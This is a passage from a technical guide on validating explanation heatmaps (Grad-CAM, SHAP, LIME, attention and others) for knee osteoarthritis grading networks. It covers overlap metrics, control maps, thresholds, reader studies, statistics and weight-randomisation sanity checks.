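With Tiulpin and Saarakkala's 0.45-millimetre pixels, a 32-pixel cell would cover about 14 millimetres. A larger input image or a finer grid gives a more detailed heatmap. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of the GoogLeNet network to get a grid of 14 by 14 instead of 7 by 7. On everyday photographs, the share of objects it located wrongly when allowed five guesses fell from 49 to 43 per cent, but the share it named wrongly on its first guess rose from 32 to 35 per cent. A heatmap assembled from small patches can be finer still, but only if the network is built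 to work on patches.

### Other ways to compute a heatmap

**Pixel gradients.** The simplest alternative calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The heatmap has the X-ray's full resolution but usually looks speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to several copies of the image and averaging their heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues note that pixel gradients also look nearly identical for different categories. This is a serious drawback for KL grades, where the checker wants to know why the output was grade 2 and not grade 1.

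A gradient also measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. A large osteophyte may have raised the score so far that making it a little brighter changes nothing. Integrated gradients address this by starting from a baseline image, often a black one, and changing it gradually into the X-ray. The method averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's total change in brightness:

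contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂z_c/∂xᵢ from baseline to X-ray

Here xᵢ is the pixel's brightness in the X-ray and bᵢ is its brightness in the baseline. The contributions add up to the difference between the two images' scores, so this heatmap also divides up the score. The choice of baseline matters for knees because the joint space is dark. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the X-ray gets a contribution of zero, even if the network relies on its being black. Dark pixels in general get too small a contribution, so the heatmap tends to understate joint-space narrowing relative to osteophytes.

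Occlusion covers one area of the image at a time and records how the network's output changes. Teoh and colleagues describe a study by Pierson and colleagues that used this method on a network predicting knee pain. The software covered each of 32 by 32 regions with a circle of average brightness, softened at the edges, and recorded the absolute change in the predicted pain score. This required 1,024 extra runs for one X-ray. Because the change is absolute, the heatmap does not distinguish areas that raised the score from areas that lowered it.

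LIME groups neighbouring pixels of similar brightness into patches, hides random combinations of patches, and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which patches are visible. Each patch's coefficient becomes its value in the heatmap. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 random combinations per image and set the hidden patches to zero.

In both methods, the filling can look like a sign of disease. A grey disc over a dark joint space may resemble bone where the gap should be, so the network may raise the grade.

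SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between the model's output for this X-ray and its average output for a set of background images among the X-ray's pixels. In principle, a pixel's share is its average effect over all orders in which the pixels could be revealed. Nobody can compute that for a whole image, so Chapagai and colleagues used an approximation with 50 background X-rays. The choice of background determines what the heatmap means. It shows what sets this knee apart from healthy ones if the background knees are all grade 0, or from the average participant if the background is mixed.

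**Variants of Grad-CAM.** Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients in step 3 with a weighted average, so that several instances of a category can all appear in the heatmap. This might suit a knee with osteophytes at three corners, if the grid is fine enough to separate them. Instead of averaging, LayerCAM multiplies each value in a feature map by its own gradient and ignores negative gradients, which makes it more usable on the finer grids of earlier layers. In the last layer of a network that ends in average pooling, every gradient in a feature map is the same, so LayerCAM differs from Grad-CAM only in leaving out the channels with negative weights, which discards some of the evidence that separates one grade from another.

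Eigen-CAM displays the first principal component of the feature maps, which is the main pattern of variation across them. It uses neither gradients nor a grade, so the heatmap for a given image is the same whether the grade being explained is 0 or 4. Teoh and colleagues report a study in which Eigen-CAM highlighted the medial and lateral margins of the joint, and they connect those areas with narrowing and osteophytes. The heatmap shows that the network responds strongly to the margins, but it can't show that this response raised the grade, because the calculation leaves out the final layer, which turns the response into a grade.

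**Attention weights.** A vision transformer is a network that cuts the image into square patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. In each mixing step, attention weights set how much information one patch takes from each of the others. A common design adds a class token, an extra element that gathers information from all patches and is used to compute the network's output. The class token's attention weights in the last layer can serve as a heatmap. A 224-pixel-wide image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14-by-14 grid, so each cell is 10 millimetres wide on a 140-millimetre crop. Like an Eigen-CAM heatmap, this one is the same whichever grade is being explained.

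Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, compared attention weights with Grad-CAM and with a method by Chefer and colleagues, which traces a chosen output back through all the transformer's layers. Medical experts drew boxes around the abnormality in 50 images from each of four datasets, one of which contained bone X-rays with fractures, implants and other abnormalities. With a transformer pretrained on labelled photographs, the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the box in 94 per cent of the bone X-rays for both attention weights and the Chefer method, but in 56 per cent for Grad-CAM. The Chefer method matched the extent of the boxes better than attention weights did, and Chung and colleagues recommend it overall. They warn that large boxes inflated the results for bone X-rays, so the 94 per cent figure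 is weak evidence that either method can locate a 3-millimetre osteophyte.

Chapagai and colleagues also found Grad-CAM weak on a transformer. For 38 per cent of chest findings, the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the area radiologists had marked, compared with 58 per cent for a convolutional network. The evidence therefore favours a transformer-specific method for transformers, although neither study tested KL grading.

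Raza and colleagues used attention on knees, in a network that is mostly convolutional. Experts judged 78.0 per cent of its attention heatmaps clinically relevant, compared with 82.7 per cent of its Grad-CAM heatmaps. However, the attention weights control only 512 of the 4,608 values that enter the final classifier. The other 4,096 come straight from the feature maps, so the network could base a grade mainly on areas that receive little attention.

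Methods that suit the same network do not always agree. Chapagai and colleagues scored each heatmap by how strongly it concentrated on the chest. For their convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.79, depending on the hospital and the type of finding. LIME scores correlated with the other two at only 0.06 to 0.45. A checker should therefore choose the method before seeing the results, as with the reference region.

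### Layer, crop and colour scale

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, and an earlier one gives a finer grid. In a ResNet50, moving back one stage doubles the grid to 14 by 14. However, earlier layers respond to simpler patterns, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that heatmaps from these layers distinguished less well between categories. The heatmaps changed little between most neighbouring layers and more where the grid size changed. The pooling identity also applies only to the last layer before pooling.

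The width of the crop determines how many millimetres each heatmap cell covers. Halving the crop from 140 to 70 millimetres would halve the width of each cell to 10 millimetres, but the developer would have to retrain the network because every structure would look twice as large. A tight crop also makes the heatmap easier to misread, because almost any heatmap will then fall on the joint. If the crop removes a letter at the edge of the film, the network cannot use that letter, but the heatmap does not show what a version of the network given the whole film would use.

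Most software stretches the colours so that the highest value in each heatmap becomes red. A heatmap with a peak of 0.01 then looks just like one with a peak of 10. This is most misleading for grades with low scores, because weak evidence for them looks as vivid as the evidence for the predicted grade. Using one fixed colour scale for all knees and grades avoids the problem, as does printing the peak value beside each image. The meaning of the colours can also vary. In an example by Selvaraju and colleagues, evidence for the category is red in the Grad-CAM heatmaps but blue in the occlusion heatmaps beside them.

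### Which output to explain

By default, heatmap software highlights the areas that contributed to the score of the predicted grade. This suits categories that have little in common, such as cats and dogs, but KL grades are steps on a scale, and neighbouring grades share much of their evidence. An area that raises the scores of grades 1 and 2 equally will be bright in the heatmap for grade 2, although it had no influence on the choice between them.

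Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient, so a checker can explain the difference between two scores instead of a single score. Before clipping, the heatmap for z₂ − z₁ is the heatmap for grade 2 minus the heatmap for grade 1. Positive areas favoured grade 2, and negative areas grade 1. This fits the grade definitions better than a single score does, since the difference should be positive near the definite osteophyte that grade 2 requires. For a knee that the network graded incorrectly, the useful difference is between the scores for the predicted grade and the human readers' grade.

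Another option is the expected grade, which is the sum of each grade times its probability:

E = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄

It treats the model's output as a position on the scale. Antony, McGuinness and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis Severity using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, made a related argument about accuracy, proposing to judge predicted KL grades by their distance from the correct grade and not only by whether they match it. The heatmap for the expected grade combines the unclipped heatmaps of all five grades, each with its own weight:

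heatmap_E(i) = Σⱼ pⱼ (j − E) × heatmapⱼ(i)

Grades above E have positive weights and grades below it have negative ones. The weights add up to zero, so evidence that raises all five scores equally cancels out.

The scores from the earlier softmax example, 0.1, 0.9, 2.0, 0.6 and −1.5, give an expected grade of 1.82. The weights for grades 0 to 4 are −0.154, −0.154, 0.105, 0.166 and 0.038. Suppose all biases are zero and three areas of the knee make the following invented contributions to the scores.

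| Area | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the joint | −0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Medial edge | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Lateral compartment | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Score | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 | −1.5 |

The three outputs then lead to different heatmaps:

| Area | Score of grade 2 | Grade 2 minus grade 1 | Expected grade |
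|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the joint | 1.2 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Medial edge | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.39 |
| Lateral compartment | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.32 |

In the default heatmap, the middle of the joint is brightest. In the other two, the medial edge is brightest and the middle has almost no effect. If this knee had a medial osteophyte, the default heatmap would seem to miss it, even though the network relied on that area to choose grade 2 over grade 1. The heatmap for the expected grade also shows that the lateral compartment's healthy appearance lowers the grade, which clipping would hide.

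The expected grade also has drawbacks. It treats the step from grade 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although nothing in the KL definitions supports that. Its heatmap also fades when the network is confident. If grade 4 has a probability of 99 per cent and grade 3 has 1 per cent, their weights are only 0.0099 and −0.0099. This faint heatmap would look as strong as any other if the colour scale were stretched to its peak value.

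The difference between neighbouring grades' scores is the most direct choice for a check against the KL definitions. The expected grade is better for finding what makes a knee look more or less severe overall, and the predicted grade's score is mainly useful for comparison with published heatmaps. A checker who saves the unclipped heatmaps and the probabilities for all five grades can calculate all three heatmaps without running the network again.

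## Measuring the overlap

Suppose software enlarges a knee's heatmap to a grid of 100 by 100 cells, covering a cropped image 140 millimetres wide. All of this knee's signs of osteoarthritis are on the medial side, and the checker has merged the sites there into one reference region, a square of 400 cells that is 28 millimetres wide. The software highlights the 1,000 hottest cells, and 300 of them lie in the region. The checker could report an overlap of 0.27, 0.30, 0.43 or 0.75 from these invented numbers, depending on which of four common measures they use.

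### Counting highlighted cells

In the table, "shared" means the cells that are both highlighted and in the reference region.

| Measure | Formula | Example | Reaches 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | shared / highlighted | 300 / 1,000 = 0.30 | No highlighted cell is outside the region |
| Recall | shared / region | 300 / 400 = 0.75 | The highlighted area includes the whole region |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | shared / (highlighted + region − shared) | 300 / 1,100 = 0.27 | The two areas are identical |
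| Dice | 2 × shared / (highlighted + region) | 600 / 1,400 = 0.43 | The two areas are identical |

A heatmap can easily score well on precision or recall alone. A single highlighted cell on the medial edge gives a precision of 1, and highlighting the entire X-ray gives a recall of 1. IoU and Dice penalise both highlighting too much and highlighting too little. Each can be calculated from the other, using Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so they always rank heatmaps in the same order. Dice is higher whenever the overlap is partial, and a Dice of 0.43 in one paper represents the same overlap as an IoU of 0.27 in another.

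The highest possible IoU in the example is 0.40, because the region has 400 cells and the highlighted area has 1,000. The maximum is always the smaller area divided by the larger, and it is reached when the larger area contains all of the smaller one. If the reference were one osteophyte in a 10-millimetre square of about 50 cells, the same highlighted area could reach at most 0.05. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) describes IoU and Dice as poorly suited to very small structures for related reasons, and adds that averaging over large and small structures hides the low scores of the small ones. Joint-space narrowing and osteophytes therefore need separate results, each reported with its maximum possible IoU.

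For small structures, *Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends considering detection instead of outlining. In knees, this means counting how many osteophyte sites the heatmap found, regardless of whether it traced their shape. But the difficulty with small structures returns if a site counts as found only when its IoU reaches some minimum. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists IoU, when used as this kind of criterion, among the measures that small structures affect.

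Some studies draw a box around the highlighted cells before measuring. Chung and colleagues highlighted the top 5 per cent of each heatmap, drew the tightest box around it and calculated the IoU between that box and the experts' box. On a knee with one hot spot at each edge of the joint, the box would also include everything between them. Chung and colleagues recommend using detailed outlines instead of boxes in future work.

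Padding also changes the target. *KneeFS-Net* (2026) uses bone landmarks to set boxes for the medial edge, the lateral edge and the medial joint space, then pads each box by 35 per cent on every side. This makes each box 1.7 times as wide and as high, and nearly triples its area. A checker who pads a region to allow for a coarse heatmap should report the size of the padded region.

### Using the heat values

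The pointing game uses only the hottest point of the heatmap, so it needs no highlighted area. It counts a hit if that point lies in the reference region and a miss otherwise, and the hit rate is hits / (hits + misses). It fairly tests whether the strongest evidence is in the right place, but if a knee has osteophytes on both sides, a heatmap can score a hit even when it omits one of them.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game for photographs and widened each target by 15 pixels on every side, because some of the heatmaps were only 7 cells across. On a knee crop 224 pixels and 140 millimetres wide, 15 pixels would be 9.4 millimetres. A 10-millimetre square around an osteophyte would grow to almost 29 millimetres across, with eight times the area, and a hit would show little more than that the heatmap peaked on the same side of the joint as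 the osteophyte.

Another measure adds up the heat in the region and divides it by all the heat in the image:

share of heat = (sum of heat in the region) / (sum of heat in the image)

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls this measure relevance mass accuracy, and *Score-CAM* (2019) calls it an energy-based pointing game. The measure requires values of zero or more, so if a heatmap uses negative values for evidence against the grade, the checker has to set them to zero first.

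The share of heat that falls on a region is hard to interpret without knowing the region's size. Zhang (2026), in *Learning Coarse-to-Fine Osteoarthritis Representations under Noisy Hierarchical Labels*, measured how much of the heat fell on cartilage in knee MRI scans, and the highest average was 9.4 per cent. That would be a strong result if cartilage filled 1 per cent of the scan, but if it filled 9 per cent, evenly spread heat would give about the same figure. Zhang acknowledges that the analysis had no random or size-matched control.

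Enrichment, which Chapagai and colleagues used on chest X-rays, corrects for size:

enrichment = (share of heat in the region) / (region's share of the image)

If 24 per cent of the heat in the example falls in the region, which covers 4 per cent of the image, enrichment is 24 / 4 = 6. A heatmap with uniform heat scores 1. The maximum here is 100 / 4 = 25, but it depends on the crop. If the developer had trimmed the image to 70 millimetres, the same region would cover 16 per cent of it and enrichment could not exceed 6.25. Values from differently cropped images are therefore not directly comparable, although 1 means the same for any crop.

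Faint heat spread over the background lowers the share and the enrichment but does not change the highlighted area. Suppose the heat in the example totals 100 units, and the checker adds 0.01 units to each of the 10,000 cells. The total doubles to 200 while the region's heat rises only from 24 to 28, so the region's share falls from 24% to 14% and enrichment falls from 6 to 3.5. The 1,000 hottest cells stay the same, so precision, recall, IoU and Dice do not change. When enrichment and IoU disagree, the cause is often this kind of background, which speckled pixel-gradient heatmaps tend to have.

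### What a control map would score

If 1,000 highlighted cells were scattered at random, about 40 would land in the region and the IoU would be 0.03. The heatmap's IoU of 0.27 is nine times as high, but this is weak evidence that it highlights the signs in this knee, because the joint is always in the middle of the image. A better comparison is a control map, which is a heatmap that contains no information about this knee, or none about this trained model. The checker scores it in the same way.

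The most useful control is the average heatmap of many other patients. The checker aligns the crops so that the medial side always faces the same way, averages the heatmaps and highlights the 1,000 hottest cells in the average. Because the knees are centred, this average might cover 270 of the 400 cells, and its IoU would be 270 / (1,000 + 400 − 270) = 0.24. The knee's own heatmap covered only 30 more cells, so the checker could get nearly all of its 0.27 IoU without looking at the knee.

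On real data, simply averaging the reference regions can match or outperform many heatmap methods. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays against the average of the reference regions in their training and validation images. They scored overlap across all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. For collapsed lungs, the average region scored 0.142, and only XRAI did significantly better, at 0.224. Grad-CAM was statistically indistinguishable from the average, and four gradient methods were worse. For pneumonia, the average region scored 0.465 and beat every method except XRAI.

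Arun and colleagues averaged the reference regions, whereas the example above averages the heatmaps. The average reference region shows how much overlap someone could get just by knowing where disease usually appears, while the average heatmap shows what this model's heatmaps have in common regardless of the knee. Both are easy to make, and a checker can report both, provided that the patients whose images were averaged are not in the test sample.

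A cruder control is a round blob in the centre of the crop or, for the pointing game, the central point. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, always pointing at the centre hit the target in 69.5 per cent of cases on one photograph collection and 27.7 per cent on another with smaller and more scattered objects. Class activation mapping reached 80.8 and 41.6 per cent respectively. A hit rate of 70 per cent could therefore be good or no better than pointing at the centre, depending on where the targets are. Knee crops are more uniform than either collection.

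Another patient's heatmap is a stricter control because it has the same texture and sharpness as the real one. The checker should choose a patient with the same predicted grade and affected compartment. If the knee's own heatmap still scores higher, the difference comes from something specific to that knee. Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, used a similar control for maps made from radiologists' eye movements rather than from a network. They replaced each reading with readings of other patients who had the same finding, described with the same location words. The hit rate fell by 28 percentage points and the IoU by 0.08. They found a match for 948 of 987 cases, and a knee checker should also report how many knees had no match.

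If a knee has signs on only one side, the checker can also score the heatmap against the mirrored region in the healthy compartment. Suppose the signs are medial, and 300 highlighted cells fall in the medial region and 290 in its lateral mirror image. The heatmap then covers the joint but does not pick out the diseased side. Heat in the healthy compartment is not necessarily an error, but this result cannot support a claim about the medial signs.

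A heatmap from a network with random weights is a further control, used mainly to test faithfulness.

A small lead over the average heatmap doesn't prove that the model ignores the individual knee. If most knees in the sample have medial disease, the average heatmap will be hot on the medial side, and a network that locates the disease correctly every time will beat it only narrowly. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem for software that predicts where people look in photographs. One measure, shuffled AUC, discounts the places where people usually look, and it penalises a central prediction even when people did look at the centre. For knees, the remedy is to report the unusual ones separately. In a knee with only lateral signs, the average heatmap should do badly, so a heatmap that follows the disease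 can beat it by a wider margin.

The choice of measure can decide whether a control wins. Bylinskii and colleagues tested how well a simple central map and one real person's gaze each matched the gaze of a whole group. The central map scored higher on a measure that adds up the overlap of two maps (0.45 against 0.38), but the person's gaze scored much higher on a measure that takes the average brightness at the points people looked at (1.65 against 0.92). Similarly, in the results of Lee and colleagues, a map of where each finding usually lies came fairly close to their best method on IoU (0.27 against 0.36) but was far behind on hit rate (50 per cent against 83). A checker should therefore compare heatmap and control on at least one measure based on area and one based on the hottest point.

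Control maps provide a low reference point for judging an overlap score. To get a high one, the checker needs a second reader to mark the same knees without seeing the reference. Chapagai and colleagues had such marks for chest X-rays, and their radiologists hit the reference region only 89 per cent of the time.

### Choosing the threshold

The 1,000 highlighted cells in the example were an arbitrary choice. The table shows what other thresholds might give, again with invented counts.

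| Highlighted cells | In region, this knee's heatmap | IoU | In region, average heatmap | IoU | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.20 | 80 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 180 | 0.29 | 150 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.27 | 270 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 360 | 0.18 | 350 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The lead over the average heatmap ranges from 0.06 at 400 cells to almost nothing at 2,000. A checker who tried all four thresholds and reported only the one they preferred could therefore show a lead of 0.06 or almost none. In Zhang's MRI study, the network with the highest overlap had a Dice of 0.18 when the top 5 per cent of the scan counted as highlighted and 0.12 when the top 10 per cent did.

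Many studies instead highlight every cell above a fixed fraction of the peak, such as 20 per cent. The size of the highlighted area then depends on how sharply the heat is concentrated. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) compares six methods of locating objects in photographs and reports that the best fraction varied widely between datasets and networks. The methods hardly differed on scores that did not depend on a threshold. Some had spread the heat more widely, which raised their score at a fixed threshold without putting the heat in a better place.

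One solution is to highlight exactly as many cells as the reference region has. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* defines rank accuracy as the share of these cells that fall in the region. In the example, it is 180 / 400 = 0.45. With this method, precision, recall and Dice all equal rank accuracy, and the maximum score is 1. The number of highlighted cells changes with each knee's reference region, so the method suits a sample in which some knees have one small osteophyte and others have signs at every site.

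Average precision avoids choosing altogether. The checker lowers the threshold in steps and, at each step l, multiplies the precision by the gain in recall since the previous step:

average precision = Σₗ precisionₗ × (recallₗ − recallₗ₋₁)

With the four steps in the table and a last step that highlights all 10,000 cells, the average precision is 0.34 for the knee's own heatmap and 0.27 for the average heatmap. Uniform heat would score 0.04, the region's share of the image. Arun and colleagues used a measure of this kind because their reference regions were small, and it is a sensible main result for knees too. An average precision of 0.34 is hard to picture, so reporting an IoU or a hit rate beside it helps the reader.

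If the checker wants a fixed threshold, it should come from knees outside the test sample. Lee and colleagues used separate patients to choose a threshold for each type of map, including the controls. Tuning the threshold for the model's heatmap but not for the control would give the heatmap an unfair advantage.

A heatmap can be zero everywhere after clipping, whatever the threshold. Chapagai and colleagues counted such heatmaps as misses and gave them an enrichment of 1. Dropping them would remove some of the model's worst cases.

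### Asking experts to rate heatmaps

Many developers ask radiologists whether a heatmap looks right instead of measuring overlap. An expert can recognise a sign that the reference region omits and can accept a heatmap that highlights a spot two millimetres from an osteophyte. But experts can also rate heatmaps too generously. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists gave high ratings to guided backpropagation, a variant of pixel gradients. In the chest X-ray tests by Arun and colleagues, that method did no better than the average reference region for collapsed lungs and did worse for pneumonia.

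A rating is informative only if the readers could have rejected the heatmap, so the checker mixes in control maps without telling the readers which are which. Another patient's heatmap is a better control than an average one, because averaging produces a smooth, symmetrical picture that readers soon learn to spot. All heatmaps need the same colour scale and smoothing because, as Bylinskii and colleagues point out, people who compare such maps by eye attend mostly to the brightest places and are strongly influenced by contrast.

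A workable procedure for each knee is:

1. The reader sees the plain X-ray, without the grade, the model's output or any clinical notes, and marks the signs of osteoarthritis on it.
2. The software adds a heatmap, which is either the knee's own or a control.
3. The reader answers two questions: "Is the hottest area on the joint?" and "Is the hottest area on a sign that you marked?"
4. The reader notes any marked sign that the heatmap leaves cold.

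Readers should mark the signs before seeing a heatmap, because a red patch at the edge of a bone can persuade them that a faint osteophyte is there. No reader should see both the real and the control heatmap of one knee in the same session. Half of the readers can start with the real heatmap and half with the control, then swap some weeks later.

The two questions need separate results. Suppose readers place 97 per cent of the real heatmaps and 96 per cent of the control maps on the joint, but only 64 per cent of the real heatmaps and 52 per cent of the controls on a sign of the disease. The 97 per cent reflects how the images were cropped, since the controls score almost the same. Only the difference of 12 percentage points on the second question is evidence that the heatmaps follow the disease. A single question about whether the heatmap is "clinically relevant" would have mixed the two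 results. The 82.7 per cent that Raza and colleagues' experts gave to Grad-CAM is also hard to judge without a figure for control maps.

At least two readers, and preferably three, should rate every heatmap without conferring, and the checker should report their agreement on each question as both kappa and the percentage of matching answers. The percentage is needed because kappa can be low on the joint question, where almost every answer is "yes", even if the readers rarely differ. A low kappa on the sign question is itself a finding, because it means that the heatmaps are too vague, or the signs too doubtful, for experts to say whether they coincide.

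The readers should not be the people who drew the reference region. *KneeFS-Net* has a similar problem with its grades. Three radiologists graded each knee independently and their majority vote became the reference, so comparing each radiologist with it would favour the radiologists, as the paper acknowledges.

### Which knees to score

A random sample of 200 knees from the OAI's first visit would include only about seven with grade 4. The checker should draw a fixed number of knees from each grade, such as 50, and report the grades separately. Any overall figure should weight each grade by its share of the full dataset, because otherwise the conspicuous signs of grade 4 would count for far more than they do in practice.

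Within each grade, the checker should also sample correctly and incorrectly graded knees separately, because a check limited to correct outputs can overstate how well the heatmaps match the anatomy. In the chest study, the convolutional network's hit rate at one hospital was 54 per cent for all the findings radiologists had marked and 69 per cent for those the network had detected. Whether a wrong grade is too high or too low also matters, because if it is too high, there may be no lesion for the heatmap to highlight.

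The images within each group must be chosen at random. Chung and colleagues found that, for the methods they tested, they could pick images with accurate heatmaps or images with inaccurate ones. Readers therefore can't judge the other heatmaps from a figure showing four hand-picked knees.

### Two knees, one patient

Most participants in the OAI and MOST contribute two knees, and those are not independent. They share a body weight, an age, often a disease pattern, and the same X-ray session. Treating them as separate patients makes the results look more certain than they are. For an average score, the effective number of knees is approximately

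n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of knees, m is the number per patient and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two knees from one patient. With 200 knees from 100 patients and a correlation of 0.5, the sample is worth 200 / 1.5 = 133 independent knees, and the correct confidence interval is 22 per cent wider than the naive one.

A bootstrap by patient accounts for the correlation without requiring an estimate of it. For every knee, the checker subtracts the control map's score from the heatmap's score. The software then draws patients at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample. It keeps all the knees of each patient drawn and averages the differences. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 per cent of the averages form the confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the check has not shown that the heatmap does better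 than the control. If the sample is stratified by grade, the software can apply the weights for each grade within every repetition.

Lee and colleagues used this procedure and kept all of a patient's findings together. Their best method beat a simpler one by 3.5 percentage points in hit rate, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.3. A different statistical test, which gave equal weight to each patient instead of each finding, produced a p-value of 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The checker should therefore decide beforehand whether each knee or each patient counts once.

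Scoring several trained copies of a network does not enlarge the sample either. Tiulpin and Saarakkala's system, for instance, has ten networks, so a checker who scores each network's heatmap should average the ten scores for each knee before the bootstrap.

The intervals will often be wide. With 50 knees from 50 different patients and a hit rate of 60 per cent, the interval is about 14 percentage points either way. *Metrics reloaded* recommends confidence intervals for every measure when the test set is small or the reference is imperfect, and a check on knee osteoarthritis usually has both problems. Distinguishing a 60 per cent hit rate from a control map's 50 per cent within a single grade will usually take a few hundred knees. The OAI's first visit has 295 knees of grade 4, which will usually be too few once some have gone into training.

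## Testing whether the heatmap reflects the model

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. On a knee X-ray, it would mark the joint surfaces and the outline of each osteophyte. Its output would overlap well with most reference regions and would probably score higher than another patient's heatmap, because the edges come from the knee being graded. But an edge detector never uses the network, so it would produce the same picture whether the network was well trained, badly trained or had random weights. A good overlap score therefore can't establish that a heatmap is faithful, even if the heatmap scores higher than its control maps.

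Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared heatmaps of photographs with the output of an edge detector and found that some methods' heatmaps were strikingly similar to it. They also showed how this can happen in an untrained network. Their example network has a single layer, which slides a three-by-three grid of weights over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. For a given set of weights, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine grid positions covering that pixel gave a positive result. That pattern is the same throughout an evenly grey area, so the heatmap is flat there. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the heatmap even if the weights are random.

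Arun and colleagues found the same problem in chest X-rays. For pneumonia, heatmaps from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation overlapped the reference boxes no better with a trained network than with one whose weights were random. Heatmaps from two smoothed gradient methods overlapped the boxes better when the weights were random. Only heatmaps from Grad-CAM, plain pixel gradients, XRAI and a combination of Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation overlapped better after training.

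Knee researchers still use overlap between heatmaps and anatomy as evidence about the model. *VL-OrdinalFormer* (2026), for example, cites the match between its Grad-CAM heatmaps and the diagnostic criteria to support its KL grading network. Several tests can show whether such a match depends on the network.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing a heatmap method by erasing what the network has learned and checking whether the heatmap changes. Software replaces the final layer's weights with random numbers, recomputes the heatmap, and repeats this for each earlier layer in turn until no trained weights remain. A heatmap that reflects the trained network should change substantially. If it hardly changes, the method has failed, because its heatmaps depend little on what the network learned.

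In the original experiment, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a photograph classifier, Inception v3, in 17 stages. The heatmaps from pixel gradients and Grad-CAM changed, while those from guided backpropagation stayed the same. In the integrated gradients heatmaps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, but positive and negative values had changed places. A rank correlation that ignored the signs therefore stayed high, while one that included them dropped to zero almost at once.

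The test requires no retraining, so a checker can run it on any knee network whose weights are available:

1. Choose about 100 knees and one output, such as the expected grade, and keep to that output throughout. A randomised network will predict different grades, and a heatmap for another grade would differ anyway.
2. Randomise the network from the final layer downwards and save the heatmaps at every stage. Repeat this with several sets of random weights.
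3. Compare each heatmap with the original on the grid where the software computed it, such as 7 by 7. Enlarging makes heatmaps smoother and more alike.
4. Measure the overlap with the reference region at every stage. By the end, it should be no better than a control map's.

The checker also needs a pass mark. To set one, Arun and colleagues compared 50 random pairs of heatmaps from the trained network, each pair from two different patients. A method passed if randomisation made its heatmaps less similar to the originals than these pairs were to each other. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. This pass mark may be too lenient for knees, because the joint is in the middle of every crop. If different patients' heatmaps have an average similarity of 0.80, a randomised heatmap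 could pass at 0.75 despite differing little from the original.

### Training on shuffled grades

In Adebayo and colleagues' other test, a developer shuffles the labels among the training images and trains a fresh copy of the network on them. This breaks the link between image and label, so the copy can only memorise which label goes with which image. Adebayo and colleagues trained each copy until it was more than 95 per cent accurate on its training images, although it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its heatmaps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

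A faithful method should give clearly different heatmaps for the two networks. Pixel gradients and Grad-CAM did so on small images of handwritten digits. With guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, the digit was still recognisable. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate explanation.

For knees, the developer would shuffle the KL grades, which requires a full training run. The result is also harder to interpret than for digits. A network that memorises individual knees has to tell them apart, and the joint may well be where they differ most, so some heat could remain there after shuffling even if the method is faithful. But the heatmap should lose its connection with the disease, so a checker can test whether the heat is still concentrated in the compartment with signs of osteoarthritis.

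### What a pass is worth

A method that fails either test is unsuitable for explaining a trained network. Passing is much weaker evidence, because random noise generated anew each time would also pass. The low similarity after randomisation reported in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights, though the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

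For Grad-CAM on a network that ends in average pooling, the first stage is almost impossible to fail, because the final layer's weights are the heatmap's channel weights and randomising them is bound to scramble it. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised this layer of their convolutional network, the average correlation with the original heatmaps was 0.03, and it was −0.01 when they also randomised the last block of layers before it. Their vision transformer passed too. Yet at the hospital that supplied the training data, the heatmaps' concentration on the chest did not help to separate the convolutional network's correct positive findings from its false ones. This measure of concentration scored 0.48, where 0.5 is chance.

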